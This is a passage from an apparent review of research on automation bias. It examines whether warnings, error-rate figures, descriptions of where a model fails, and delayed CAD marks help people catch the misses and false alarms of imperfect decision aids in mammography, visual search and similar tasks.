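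Nobody checked whether people had taken in the warning. The ten extra trials that stated which button to press showed whether people were looking at the images, but not whether they remembered which error to watch for. The warning also appeared only once, before the first of 120 images. A question at the end, such as "Which type of error did the instructions describe as most concerning?", would have separated people who knew about the error but overlooked it from people who never registered the warning. If people never registered the warning, a null result doesn't show what happens when they know which error to expect.

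Kunar and Watson also found that a mild warning about CAD made little difference to how people searched mammograms, so the problem isn't limited to these participants. Professionals with a reason to care might still respond better.

### Which premise is weakest?

The Sandia task makes it hard to test the premises separately, because a person who overlooks a T that the model missed may have searched properly but failed to see it because it was faint. Tasks with more visible problems make this easier. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments with a simple flight simulation. Students used a joystick to track a moving circle while they watched gauges and a map for events that required a response. An automated aid announced the events and recommended what to do. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

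In one study, students without the aid responded on average to 97% of six critical events. Students with the aid, which failed to announce these events, did much worse. The events were plainly visible to anyone watching, so the third premise held.

Another study, of 144 students working alone or in pairs, tested whether training helped. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group learned that people using such aids make two kinds of error, missing problems the aid doesn't announce and following its wrong instructions, and learned how to avoid both.

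The third group followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.3 for those who had to check the aid and 3.8 for those who could check it. But the training did not significantly change how many unannounced events they overlooked, which averaged 1.9 of six across the whole study. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the journal version, reports the same pattern. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions did not significantly affect either type of error.

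Skitka reports that naming the errors worked better than telling people they must check, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that naming them worked better than the ordinary training. With about 32 individuals or pairs in each group, the difference between 2.6 and 3.3 is only about one and a half standard errors. The study could also have missed a modest effect on unannounced events, because it could reliably detect only a reduction of at least about 1.3 out of six.

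A wrong instruction resembles a model false alarm, and an unannounced event resembles a model miss. People warned about wrong instructions can act on the warning whenever the aid gives an instruction, but people warned about unannounced events have to keep watching when nothing prompts them to. The second premise may therefore be more plausible for false alarms than for misses, even when both are easy to see. In the Sandia results, the improvement with the general warning was also larger for false alarms than for misses, but the difference is well within chance.

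A warning can also have less effect than seeing the aid fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and excluded one from the analysis. When something broke, an aid raised an alarm and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two out of ten faults during training.

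In the test that followed, the aid detected nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had already seen the aid miss faults. The students with that experience had also been looking up information about the system more often when there was no alarm, 19 times a minute compared with 14. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% overlooking it. There were only about ten students in each group, but the first difference is large enough to be significant.

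The warned students knew that the aid could fail and were able to detect a fault that it missed, as most of them did the second time. But they did not act on this knowledge until the aid had failed once. The Sandia participants had less chance to learn this way because they got no feedback.

The benefit was also limited to the type of error the students had seen. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues conclude that people can lose trust in one of an aid's functions and still trust another. A fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked up everything they needed to refute it, so the third premise can fail even when people check thoroughly and the evidence is on the screen.

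The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is accurate if "prevented" means eliminated. But Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after their training, so instructions can at least reduce one of the bias's effects.

At Sandia, the first premise holds for many people who accepted false alarms, since they usually answered too quickly to have checked. It holds only partly for misses, because some people searched and didn't find the T. The third premise almost certainly holds for false alarms but is less secure for misses, since even people without an aid found only 74% of the targets. People given the miss warning caught far fewer, 31%, so the difficulty of the targets can't explain why the warning achieved so little.

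The second premise has the least support. In the fifth experiment, response times to the aid's errors did not differ significantly between the three warnings, so there is no sign that people warned about misses spent longer on them than people warned about false alarms. Response times are a crude measure of checking, but an eye tracker could record how many of the ten letters people look at in unmarked images before and after they read a warning. The second premise is false if that number stays the same, and the third is false if it rises but people still overlook the targets.

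## Mild warnings and strong warnings

The Sandia researchers warned people to look out for the aid's errors but did not suggest doing without it. In three experiments on mammograms, Kunar and Watson had some participants read about the benefits of CAD and others about its drawbacks. The message was mild in the first experiment. In the other two, it was more forceful and included an order either to use the aid or to ignore it.

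### The mammograms and the messages

Each experiment had 40 participants from the University of Warwick, and 20 read each message. None had been trained to read mammograms, so the researchers pasted the same four cancers into real mammograms throughout and showed people beforehand what to look for. They placed each cancer where it was easy to make out when looked at directly, so most misses should have come from not looking in the right place. At Sandia, people could look at a faint T and not recognise it.

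The aid marked images with a red box. In the second experiment, 100 images contained a cancer and 100 did not. The box surrounded the cancer in 60 images and something else in 20, and the other 20 cancers had no box. A box also appeared on 25 of the images without a cancer. The third experiment kept the 100 images with a cancer but had 900 without one, which lowered target prevalence from 50% to 10%. A box appeared on 225 of those 900 images. The first experiment had the same proportions as the second but twice as many images. Half of its masses were benign, and people who found a mass had to say whether it was benign or cancerous.

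| Experiment | Message about benefits | Message about costs |
|---|---|---|
| First (mild) | The boxes "greatly help people find a cancer when it is present" | The boxes are "likely to cause you to miss a cancer" if used incorrectly |
| Second and third (strong) | The same claim, a statement that the boxes have accurately predicted where the cancer is, and the request "Please use the CAD cues" | People can rely on the boxes and "not search the mammogram properly", the boxes are often "INCORRECT", and the order "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them" |

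### What the strong warning changed

The mild message made no significant difference to misses or false alarms. The table compares people who read the strong warning with people who were told to use the boxes. Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations, and is unrelated to d′. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the message has an effect than if it has none.

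| What the aid showed | 50% of images had a cancer | 10% of images had a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong box, with a cancer elsewhere (combined error) | Fewer misses (d = 0.69, Bayes factor 1.94) | No significant difference |
| A wrong box and no cancer (model false alarm) | Fewer false alarms (d = 0.72, Bayes factor 2.29) | Fewer false alarms (d = 0.96, Bayes factor 8.65) |
| No box, with a cancer (model miss) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
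| A correct box | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The strong warning helped only when the aid had drawn a wrong box. It did not noticeably help people find the cancers the aid had left unmarked, although model misses were the errors that people at Sandia found hardest to catch. This is understandable, since an unmarked cancer has no box to ignore.

The evidence at 50% prevalence is weak. Kunar and Watson class a Bayes factor between one and three as "anecdotal". An experiment with 20 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in misses runs from about 0.05 to 1.3, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. These results don't support Kunar and Watson's claim that a few simple instructions can "dramatically improve" people's performance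 with CAD.

Because the groups were small, the first experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of the mild message. Kunar and Watson did not test the mild and strong messages against each other. A rough comparison based on their false-alarm statistics puts the difference between the two messages' effects at 1.8 to 2.4 standard errors, depending on whether the effects were in the same direction. The first experiment also differed in other ways, such as including benign masses. It is plausible that stronger wording works better, but the experiments don't establish it.

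### Better search or a different decision?

The best evidence for the strong warning is its effect on sensitivity. For images with a wrong box, d′ was higher among people who had read the warning, by 1.15 standard deviations at 50% prevalence (Bayes factor 36) and 0.90 at 10% (Bayes factor 6). At 50% prevalence, c did not change for these images, which is the pattern expected if people found more cancers and also made fewer false alarms. For example, if their hit rate rose from 70% to 80% and their false alarm rate fell from 20% to 12%, d′ would rise from about 1.4 to 2.0 and c would stay at about 0.2. If people had merely become more reluctant to answer "present", they would have made fewer false alarms but missed more cancers.

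The warning more likely raised d′ by changing what people did after seeing a wrong box than by making them better at recognising a cancer. On images without a box, the two groups had about the same d′. Someone who rejects a wrong box and keeps searching will make fewer false alarms and find more of the cancers outside it, even if she is no better at recognising one.

People who read the warning did not appear to search for longer overall. They averaged 1.6 seconds per image in the second experiment, compared with 1.7 seconds for the other group. But these averages cover every kind of image. If people rejected boxes faster and spent the time saved on the rest of the mammogram, the averages would not show it.

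At 10% prevalence, the warning also shifted the criterion, making people less willing to answer "present" in general, so general caution may explain part of the drop in false alarms. Their d′ was higher for correct boxes too, although they didn't miss significantly fewer of the cancers inside them. A correct box can't produce a false alarm, so the false alarm rate used to calculate this d′ must come from other images. If it came from images with a wrong box, the higher d′ for correct boxes reflects the same drop in false alarms rather than a separate improvement.

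Kunar and Watson think the warning failed to reduce misses at 10% prevalence because it couldn't overcome the low-prevalence effect. Another possibility is that people found more cancers but were less often right by accident, when they mistook the contents of a wrong box for a cancer. In a hypothetical case, people who use the boxes find 60% of the cancers outside them and accept 20% of wrong boxes. They answer "present" on 60% + (40% × 20%) = 68% of the combined errors. If a warning raises the share of cancers they find to 66% and lowers the share of wrong boxes they accept to 5%, they still answer "present" on about 68%, so their miss rate stays about the same even though they find more cancers.

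A wrong box can also affect how people judge a mass they have already found. In the first experiment, people were more likely to call a cancer benign when the box was elsewhere in the image. They may have taken the aid's failure to mark the mass as evidence that it was harmless. Kunar and Watson say some of their laboratory's other experiments found the same effect and some did not.

### A claim, a criticism and an order

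The strong warning combined a claim that the boxes are often wrong, a statement that people who rely on them neglect the search, and an order to ignore them. Everyone in the warned group read all three, so the experiments can't show which one mattered.

The improvement appeared only on images with a box. The claim and the order are both about the boxes, so one of them probably caused most of the improvement. The statement about neglecting the search applies to every mammogram, with or without a box, so it should also have helped people find unmarked cancers, but it didn't noticeably do so.

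It matters which one, because the order to ignore the box would do harm if people obeyed it. The box surrounded 60% of the cancers. Someone who ignored it would miss those cancers as often as unmarked ones and lose the benefit of the aid. People who had read the order missed no more of the correctly marked cancers than the other group did (d = 0.11 at 50% prevalence). Kunar and Watson present this as good news, since the warning reduced the harm from wrong boxes and kept the benefit of correct ones. But people kept that benefit only because they disobeyed the order. A radiologist who followed it might do worse than these students. The claim that boxes are often wrong doesn't carry this risk, because a person can believe it and still look inside each box.

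Another problem is that the comparison group had read that the boxes were accurate and that they should use them. This encouragement may explain part of the difference between the groups, since it could have led people to accept boxes they would otherwise have checked. If the encouragement and the warning contributed equally, the warning alone would have reduced misses by about 0.35 standard deviations at 50% prevalence. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take about 130 people per group.

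In practice, though, the encouraged group may fairly represent how people come to use these aids. Kunar and Watson point out that companies selling CAD will probably advertise its benefits and say little about its errors. The full difference between the two messages is relevant for people who have heard mainly the advertising.

### How often the boxes were right

In both the second and third experiments, the warning described the boxes as often incorrect, but the boxes were wrong far more often in the third.

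| | 50% of images had a cancer | 10% of images had a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes around a cancer | 60 | 60 |
| Boxes around something else, with a cancer elsewhere | 20 | 20 |
| Boxes on images without a cancer | 25 | 225 |
| Share of boxes that were right | 60 of 105 (57%) | 60 of 305 (20%) |
| Images with a box that had a cancer | 80 of 105 (76%) | 80 of 305 (26%) |
| Images without a box that had a cancer | 20 of 95 (21%) | 20 of 695 (3%) |

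The aid was equally accurate in both experiments, marking the same share of cancers and putting a false box on a quarter of the images without cancer. But the third experiment had nine times as many images without cancer, so it also had nine times as many false boxes.

At 50% prevalence, 43% of the boxes were wrong, so "often" was a fair description, though "usually" would not have been. At 10% prevalence, 80% were wrong and the warning was clearly accurate. The other group was told that the boxes had accurately predicted where the cancer was, which was misleading at 10% prevalence because only one in five did. The drop in false alarms at that prevalence may therefore partly reflect the misleading message causing more false alarms in the other group.

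The order to ignore the boxes was poor advice in both experiments, because even unreliable boxes gave some information about whether a cancer was present. At 10% prevalence, a cancer was about nine times as likely in an image with a box as in one without.

In real screening, the share of correct boxes would be lower still. If a share p of the images contain a cancer, the share of this aid's boxes that are right is

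0.6p / [0.8p + 0.25(1 − p)]

With five cancers per 1,000 images, this comes to about 1.2%. Older commercial systems had a similar problem, and *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* (2022) puts their average at one to two false prompts per case. With five cancers per 1,000 women, fewer than one mark in 200 would be right even if such a system marked every cancer. Radiologists who use such a system will notice this without a warning, as they evidently did in the study where they rejected nearly all of the marks.

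A warning would be more useful with an aid that is usually right, because its users have less reason to expect a mistake. But a warning that such an aid's boxes are often incorrect would be false. Users would discover this after a few days, and might then take other warnings less seriously.

### Why people did not ignore the boxes

Even people instructed to ignore the boxes did worse when a box was wrong. Kunar and Watson attribute this to attentional capture, in which a conspicuous object draws a person's attention whether or not she wants to look at it, and they conclude that this response is "hard-wired". On their account, the visual system ranks places in an image by priority, and a red box ranks highest. A person can decide that the box is irrelevant and move on only after looking at it.

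Psychologists have debated for about 30 years whether people can ignore conspicuous objects. *The Attentional Capture Debate* (2023) says that people often select such objects even when they try to ignore them. Under the rival signal suppression hypothesis, these objects automatically produce a signal that attracts attention, but people can suppress it before their attention moves, as *Re-examining electrophysiological evidence for proactive suppression of salient visual distractors* (2025) explains.

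How people search may also matter. According to *Signal suppression makes search less effortful* (2025), a uniquely coloured object seems to capture attention only when people are looking for anything that stands out. Kunar and Watson's participants were looking for a mass with a particular spiky texture. If the 2025 paper is right, they should have been able to ignore a red box, so "hard-wired" is too strong a term.

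Being told to ignore something seems to help less than practice in ignoring it. Golan and Lamy (2022), in *Is Statistical Learning of a Salient Distractor's Color Implicit*, report that researchers widely agree that people can learn to ignore a distractor through experience, but disagree about whether it helps to tell people what the distractor will look like or where it will appear.

An instruction can even backfire. *Proactive distractor suppression elicited by statistical regularities in visual search* (2021) describes an experiment by Moher and Egeth in which people answered more slowly and made more errors when they learned in advance which colour to ignore than when they got no useful information about the colour. Moher and Egeth suggest that people first attend to the colour in order to reject it. An order in capital letters to ignore the red boxes might likewise make people look at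 them.

Anderson (2026), in *Distinct underlying mechanisms contribute to learning-dependent distractor rejection*, found that practice reduced distraction that instructions had not prevented. He asked 26 people to find the odd shape in a display, and told them that the uniquely coloured item would never be the target and that they could ignore it. The item still slowed them down. In a second session one or two days later, it slowed them about 40% less, and they ignored a new colour about as well as the familiar ones.

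Anderson's participants lost nothing by ignoring the coloured item. But the red box surrounded a cancer 57% of the time at 50% prevalence, so people who learned to ignore it would have found fewer cancers. Kunar and Watson suggest that people noticed how often the boxes were right and so gave them more weight. If so, people may have been able to ignore the boxes but unwilling to. The third experiment gave people much more reason to learn to ignore them, because there were 245 wrong boxes among 1,000 images. Comparing results from the first and last few hundred images would show whether the boxes lost their influence.

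Attention capture by the box cannot fully explain over-reliance, because people also over-rely on aids that don't mark the image. In *The message matters*, 152 people searched mammograms with a text message beside the image instead of a box. Ten per cent of the images contained a cancer. Overall, people still missed more cancers when the aid gave no alert, and raised more false alarms when it wrongly gave one. A text message can't draw attention to the wrong part of a breast, so its content must have influenced these people.

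The same study tested something close to a mild warning by changing the message in every alert from "Cancer Present" to "Cancer Likely" for some participants. With the less certain wording, people relied on the aid less, and the alert made less difference to how many cancers they missed. But they didn't miss significantly fewer cancers overall, and their d′ was lower.

### Do warnings work on clinicians?

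Kunar and Watson note that radiologists can be misled too. They cite a study in which eight radiologists found fewer abnormalities in areas that CAD had not marked, and another in which experienced readers relied less on CAD prompts than inexperienced readers did. They expect trainees to benefit most from a warning, and say that clinicians should repeat the experiments. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published such a replication.

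The closest test is in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023). In this study, 92 radiologists, about two thirds of them from Iran and the rest from Europe, graded the same 15 mammograms, grading each breast separately. They could click a button to see a suggested grade, which they believed came from a real AI system. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong. In one part of the study, one group first watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, a second watched one about its strengths, a third watched one about both, and a fourth watched nothing.

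The videos made no significant difference to the radiologists' errors. Over the whole study, the radiologists chose the correct grade 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Unlike Kunar and Watson's experiments, this study had a neutral group, so the effect of a warning can be separated from the effect of encouragement.

This study is still a weak test of strong warnings. The video was about medical AI in general, and nobody ordered the radiologists to ignore the suggestions. They were also grading images rather than searching for a target. The researchers divided the 92 radiologists among seven groups, or about 13 per group if the groups were equal. With groups that small, a study can reliably detect only effects larger than one standard deviation, and the strong warning's effects on students' misses and false alarms were all smaller than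 that.

Some recent studies prepare readers by showing them an aid's results instead of warning them. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), 22 British mammogram readers watched a ten-minute video about an AI tool and worked through 100 training cases. Each case showed the tool's decision alongside the correct answer, so readers could see any mistakes. Bahner and colleagues similarly let students see their aid miss faults, which worked better than a warning alone. But every reader in the 2026 study received the same training, so the study cannot show whether it helped them catch the tool's errors.

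## Telling people how often, or where, the model fails

In their strong warning, Kunar and Watson described the boxes as often incorrect but gave no figure. Researchers have also told people an aid's error rate, for example that 20% of its recommendations are wrong. Others have warned generally that AI systems make errors and can be biased, or have described when a model fails, such as when it has to tell two kinds of woodpecker apart. None of these messages identifies misses or false alarms as the error to watch for.

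A general notice that a model makes errors gives a person a reason to check its outputs, and an error rate can help her decide how much checking is worthwhile. Knowing the conditions under which the model fails also helps her choose which outputs to check, which the other two don't. Suppose an aid makes eight errors on 30 images, and seven of them fall within ten images of a recognisable kind. Someone who knows this can catch those seven by checking ten images, whereas someone who knows only the error rate would have to check nearly all 30 to be sure of catching as many.

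### A fictitious disease

In April 2026, Vicente and Matute published three experiments on error rates and general notices. Participants imagined they were clinicians looking for an invented illness in invented tissue samples. Each sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. Some participants learned that mostly dark cells meant disease, and others learned the reverse. Each sample had 80%, 70%, 60%, 40%, 30% or 20% dark cells. The results exclude people who couldn't correctly classify at least five of six practice samples, even on a second attempt.

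In the first phase, participants classified 60 samples. A label above each one showed a simulated AI's recommendation, "positive" or "negative". The AI was wrong on ten samples, which all had the same mixture of colours (40% dark cells in the first experiment and 60% in the other two). It was right on every other mixture. The AI made no errors in the first ten samples, so nobody began with a bad impression of it.

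In the second phase, participants classified 25 more samples without the AI. Five had the mixture that the AI had always got wrong, which tested whether participants had picked up its bias. Another five had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no correct answer.

The table shows how often people misclassified samples with the mixture that the AI got wrong. Each person saw ten of these in the first phase and five in the second.

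| Experiment | What people read about the AI | People | Wrong in the first phase | Wrong in the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| First | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| First | No figure | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
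| Third | No warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning, but no AI in either phase | 78 | 4% | 6% |

### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

The first experiment had 175 participants, all university students. On average, they accepted 1.3 of the ten wrong recommendations if they had read that 20% of all recommendations were wrong, 2.0 if they had read that 80% were correct, and 2.9 if they had read no figure. The researchers had rounded the true error rate of 16.7% to 20%.

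Vicente and Matute's results don't establish their conclusion that emphasising an AI's errors protects people better than emphasising its accuracy. The two groups who read a figure did not differ significantly. The gap between them in the first phase was seven percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −5 to +19). The only significant difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group given no figure, and it appeared only for the last five wrong recommendations. When the researchers accounted for which colour rule people had learned, the differences between the three groups in the first phase fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

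The results fit the simpler idea that either figure helps. The two groups who read a figure accepted about 16% of the wrong recommendations combined, compared with 29% for the group who read none. The group without a figure also accepted more wrong recommendations as the first phase went on, while the other two groups stayed fairly steady. Perhaps people who had no reason to doubt the AI gradually came to trust it because it was usually right.

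At the end, the group given no figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the truth than the other groups' estimates of 27% and 35%. Yet this group had accepted the most wrong recommendations, so having a fair idea of how often the AI failed did not keep them from accepting its errors.

An overall error rate can also be a poor guide to any particular image. This AI was never wrong on five of the mixtures and always wrong on the sixth, so the risk on the samples where people needed to be careful was five times what "20% wrong" suggested.

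In visual search, the error rate differs between marked and unmarked images, and both rates change with target prevalence. A person deciding whether to search an unmarked image needs to know how often unmarked images contain a target, which she can't work out from a single figure such as "90% accurate".

### A general warning

Vicente and Matute recruited participants online for their second experiment. All of them read that recommendations from AI systems "can help to reduce human error", and about half also read that these systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". People who read this warning accepted an average of 1.7 of the ten wrong recommendations, compared with 3.0 for the others, and later made about half as many errors on the same kind of sample. The difference between the groups across both phases was significant (p = 0.005). The warned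 group was also more likely to report having noticed errors (93% compared with 82%).

The third experiment repeated the second and added a group who read the warning but worked without the AI. These people misclassified only 4% of the samples that the AI got wrong for the other groups. The samples were therefore easy enough that, unlike at Sandia, people who looked could usually see that the AI was wrong. Nearly all the errors in the assisted groups came from following the AI.

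People who had read the warning accepted 3.2 of the AI's ten wrong recommendations, compared with 3.5 among those who had not read it. This difference was not significant, and both groups did far worse than the group that worked without the AI.

After the AI was turned off, the warned group's error rate no longer differed significantly from the unassisted group's, while the unwarned group's was still significantly higher. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning made people less likely to imitate the AI's bias. But the direct test of the warning compares the warned and unwarned groups, and their error rates did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference of nine percentage points, about two standard errors, is suggestive.

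The second and third experiments used the same warning and the same samples, so it makes sense to combine them. Weighted by precision, their results suggest that the warning reduced errors by about 9 points while people had the AI's help (95% confidence interval 1 to 16) and by about 12 points afterwards (5 to 18). The difference between the two experiments in the first phase is small enough that it could be due to chance. The combined results suggest that a general warning helps somewhat in both phases, with firmer evidence for the second.

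The warning prevented only some of the errors that the AI caused. In the second experiment, it prevented about half, assuming that people would also have misclassified 4% of these samples without the AI. In the third experiment, it prevented about a tenth.

A warning could reduce later imitation of the AI more than it reduces compliance. A person can follow a recommendation without changing her own idea of what a diseased sample looks like, so a warning might keep her from learning the wrong rule even if it doesn't make her contradict the AI. Vicente and Matute suggest that warned people in the second experiment imitated the AI less because they had followed it less. That can't explain much of the result in the third experiment, where the two groups followed it about equally often.

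The protection did not clearly extend to new cases. In the first two experiments, neither the figures nor the warning significantly changed how often people classified the evenly mixed samples in the direction of the AI's bias. In the third, people who had worked with the AI did so more often than people who had worked alone.

### Limits of the tissue task for visual search

People in these experiments judged whole images without having to search them. All the evidence was in view, so they could compare the AI's label with the sample at a glance. People who would check a label after a warning may not search a whole unmarked image after one.

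These experiments also didn't test error-specific warnings. Everyone who got a warning read the same words, which didn't mention false positives or false negatives. The AI's wrong recommendations were false positives for some participants and false negatives for others, but in the second and third experiments this made no significant difference to how often people followed the wrong recommendations or to how well the warning worked. To test error-specific warnings, the researchers would have had to tell some people to watch for false positives and others for false negatives, much as Matzen and colleagues did at Sandia.

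The experiments also don't contradict the Sandia finding that people overlook more misses than false alarms. A false negative in these experiments was a visible "negative" label above a visible sample, so, unlike a miss at Sandia, it took no more work to detect than a false positive.

The null result for error type is also imprecise. In the second experiment, errors were 20 points lower with the warning when the AI gave false positives and five points lower when it gave false negatives. These two effects did not differ significantly (p = 0.11), but each group had only about 50 people.

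### Earlier studies of framing and disclosure

Vicente and Matute cite a 2005 experiment by Lacson and colleagues whose task was closer to visual search. People had an aid to help them detect a signal letter among other letters. They used it differently depending on whether they had read that it was 80% correct or 20% incorrect.

Kim and Song, whose work Vicente and Matute also describe, compared giving people either of the same two wordings with giving them no information. The task was to choose items that would help them survive in a desert. People who read either figure reported less trust in the AI and were less likely to accept its recommendations, but the wording made no difference. This fits the simpler reading of the first tissue experiment, that either figure makes people more cautious.

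More caution helps only if people reject the wrong recommendations and keep the right ones. In the tissue experiments, information about errors didn't make people noticeably worse when the AI was right, but most of the samples it got right were very easy. Vicente and Matute report that in another study, Gaba and colleagues (2024) found that people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias.

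A study of personnel selection directly measured how much people checked, whereas the Sandia researchers could only infer it from response times. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants on its first page. For each job, it overrated two people who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages, and software recorded their clicks and the time they spent.

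One group read that an AI had produced the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that checking all the relevant information was essential. They checked more than people who had read only how the dashboard worked. A third group read that data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. The researchers were surprised that this group did not check more.

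The study therefore supports the premise that a warning can change what people check, which the Sandia research did little to support. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of disclosing errors, because the notice also included an instruction to check, and the comparison group hadn't read that the ratings came from an AI.

It is less clear whether the extra checking helped. People who opened more of the individual pages tended to choose better applicants, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.49, but this may be because conscientious people do both. The group who read about errors rated their own decisions more highly. Vicente and Matute still count this study among those where telling people about errors did not clearly protect their decisions.

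### Describing where the model fails

The tissue AI made mistakes on only one mixture of colours, but none of the messages mentioned this. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested what happens when people are told which items a model tends to get wrong. They recruited 225 Mechanical Turk workers and excluded 16 from the analysis. Some judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, some classified satellite images, and some identified birds.

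Each person classified 30 items. A third worked alone, and another third saw answers from a simulated AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. The rest saw the same answers, but ten items also came with a sentence about how the AI performed on items of that kind, for example that it confused two classes 80% of the time.

These ten items were in two groups of five. In the bird task, one group contained two species of wren and the other contained two species of woodpecker. The AI was right on two of the five items in the first group and one of the five in the second. It was right on 19 of the other 20 items, so its actual accuracy was 22 out of 30, or 73%.

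In the review and bird tasks, people who had both the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone. But their overall accuracy was not significantly higher in any of the three tasks than that of people who had the AI without descriptions, which is the comparison that isolates the effect of the descriptions. Each group had only about 23 people, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

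The descriptions clearly helped with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people who worked alone, so they were over-relying on the AI. People who also saw the descriptions did not do worse than those who worked alone. They could already tell the woodpeckers apart and needed only a reason to trust their own judgement. The descriptions made no significant difference for the other five groups of items.

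People had little room to improve on the satellite task, because they were right on about 90% of the images when working alone and could correct the AI's errors without a description. The reviews were harder, and people working alone were right on only 56% of them. Cabrera and colleagues think participants knew the AI was probably wrong on some reviews but didn't know whether to override it.

Yet the participants could have used the descriptions without judging the reviews. Each review had only two possible answers, so if the AI is right on one review in five, the opposite answer is right on the other four. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a description appeared, and copied it otherwise, would have been right on 26 of the 30 reviews, or 87%. On average, the participants scored lower than the AI, which was right on 73%. A description might work better if it included the action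 to take, such as "choose the other answer".

Cabrera and colleagues also report that, unexpectedly, people who saw descriptions of the AI's weak points seemed to rely on it more for the other 20 items, where it was nearly always right. In the bird task, however, they were not significantly more accurate on these items than people who had the AI without the descriptions. In the review task they were about seven points more accurate, but with groups of this size that difference could be due to chance.

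Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested a related kind of information in a simulation of avoiding collisions at sea. In their first experiment, some people learned from the instructions which attributes of the situation an imperfect aid used to make its recommendations. They followed the aid more and performed better. Knowing what an aid considers might help people work out what it overlooks. But people can also perform better just by following a good aid more often, without catching more of its errors.

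### Descriptions for a search aid

None of these tests of descriptions involved visual search, where a description of the model's errors is useful only if the person can tell that it applies before finding the target. A radiologist who learns that an aid misses small tumours still doesn't know which unmarked mammograms contain one. But if she learns that it misses more tumours in dense breast tissue, she can see which images to search with extra care.

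A description of where the model fails could direct people to images in which its errors are more common. Suppose the aid leaves 1,000 images unmarked, and 20 of them contain targets. If 15 of those targets are in 200 images with dense tissue, about one dense image in 13 contains a target, compared with one in 50 overall. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so they might search the dense images better. But they might search the other 800 less carefully, because only one in 160 contains a target. The greater reliance that Cabrera and colleagues describe would then lead people to overlook more of the five targets in those images.

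To test this, researchers would need an aid that, unlike Sandia's, fails more often on a kind of image people can recognise by looking. They would also need to compare putting descriptions in the instructions with putting them beside the image. Cabrera and colleagues put theirs beside each relevant item, so participants did not have to remember them or recognise when they applied.

### The legal duty to inform overseers

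The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires some of this information for high-risk systems. As Vicente and Matute summarise Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand a system's strengths and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. More generally, Vicente and Matute take the Act to mean that users need to understand how reliable a tool is and how likely it is to be biased.

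The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate human supervision. A developer might try to meet the requirement about over-reliance with a general notice. In the third tissue experiment, 85% of the people who had the AI's help and read such a notice said they noticed errors in its recommendations, but the group as a whole still accepted almost a third of the wrong ones.

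## Changing the display or the procedure instead

People read a warning once, and it helps only if they remember it and act on it, while a change to the display or the procedure affects every image. Designers can delay the aid's marks, shade them by confidence or draw more of them. Managers can plant test images or give people a reason to search harder. Targets that the model misses are the hardest errors for these measures to address, because finding one takes a full search and warnings have done little to help.

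### Searching before the marks appear

If the marks appear only after a person has searched the image, they can't draw her attention away from the rest of it, and their absence can't suggest that it is clear. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar tested this in two experiments. In each, 20 students searched 1,000 mammograms under each of two procedures. As in Kunar and Watson's third experiment, 100 of the mammograms contained a cancer: 60 with a red box around it, 20 with a box elsewhere and 20 with no box.

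In the second experiment, the boxes appeared either with the mammogram or after the student had given a first answer, which she could then change. Students missed 21% of cancers with delayed boxes and 29% with immediate ones, and false alarms did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

| What the aid did | Effect of delaying the boxes on missed cancers |
|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | More misses (11% compared with 6%) |
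| Marked something else (combined error) | Fewer misses (d = 1.10, Bayes factor 278) |
| Marked nothing (model miss) | No significant difference (d = 0.35, Bayes factor 0.65) |

Kunar suggests that students missed more of the correctly marked cancers because they stuck to their first answer. They gave the second answer after about half a second on average, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first.

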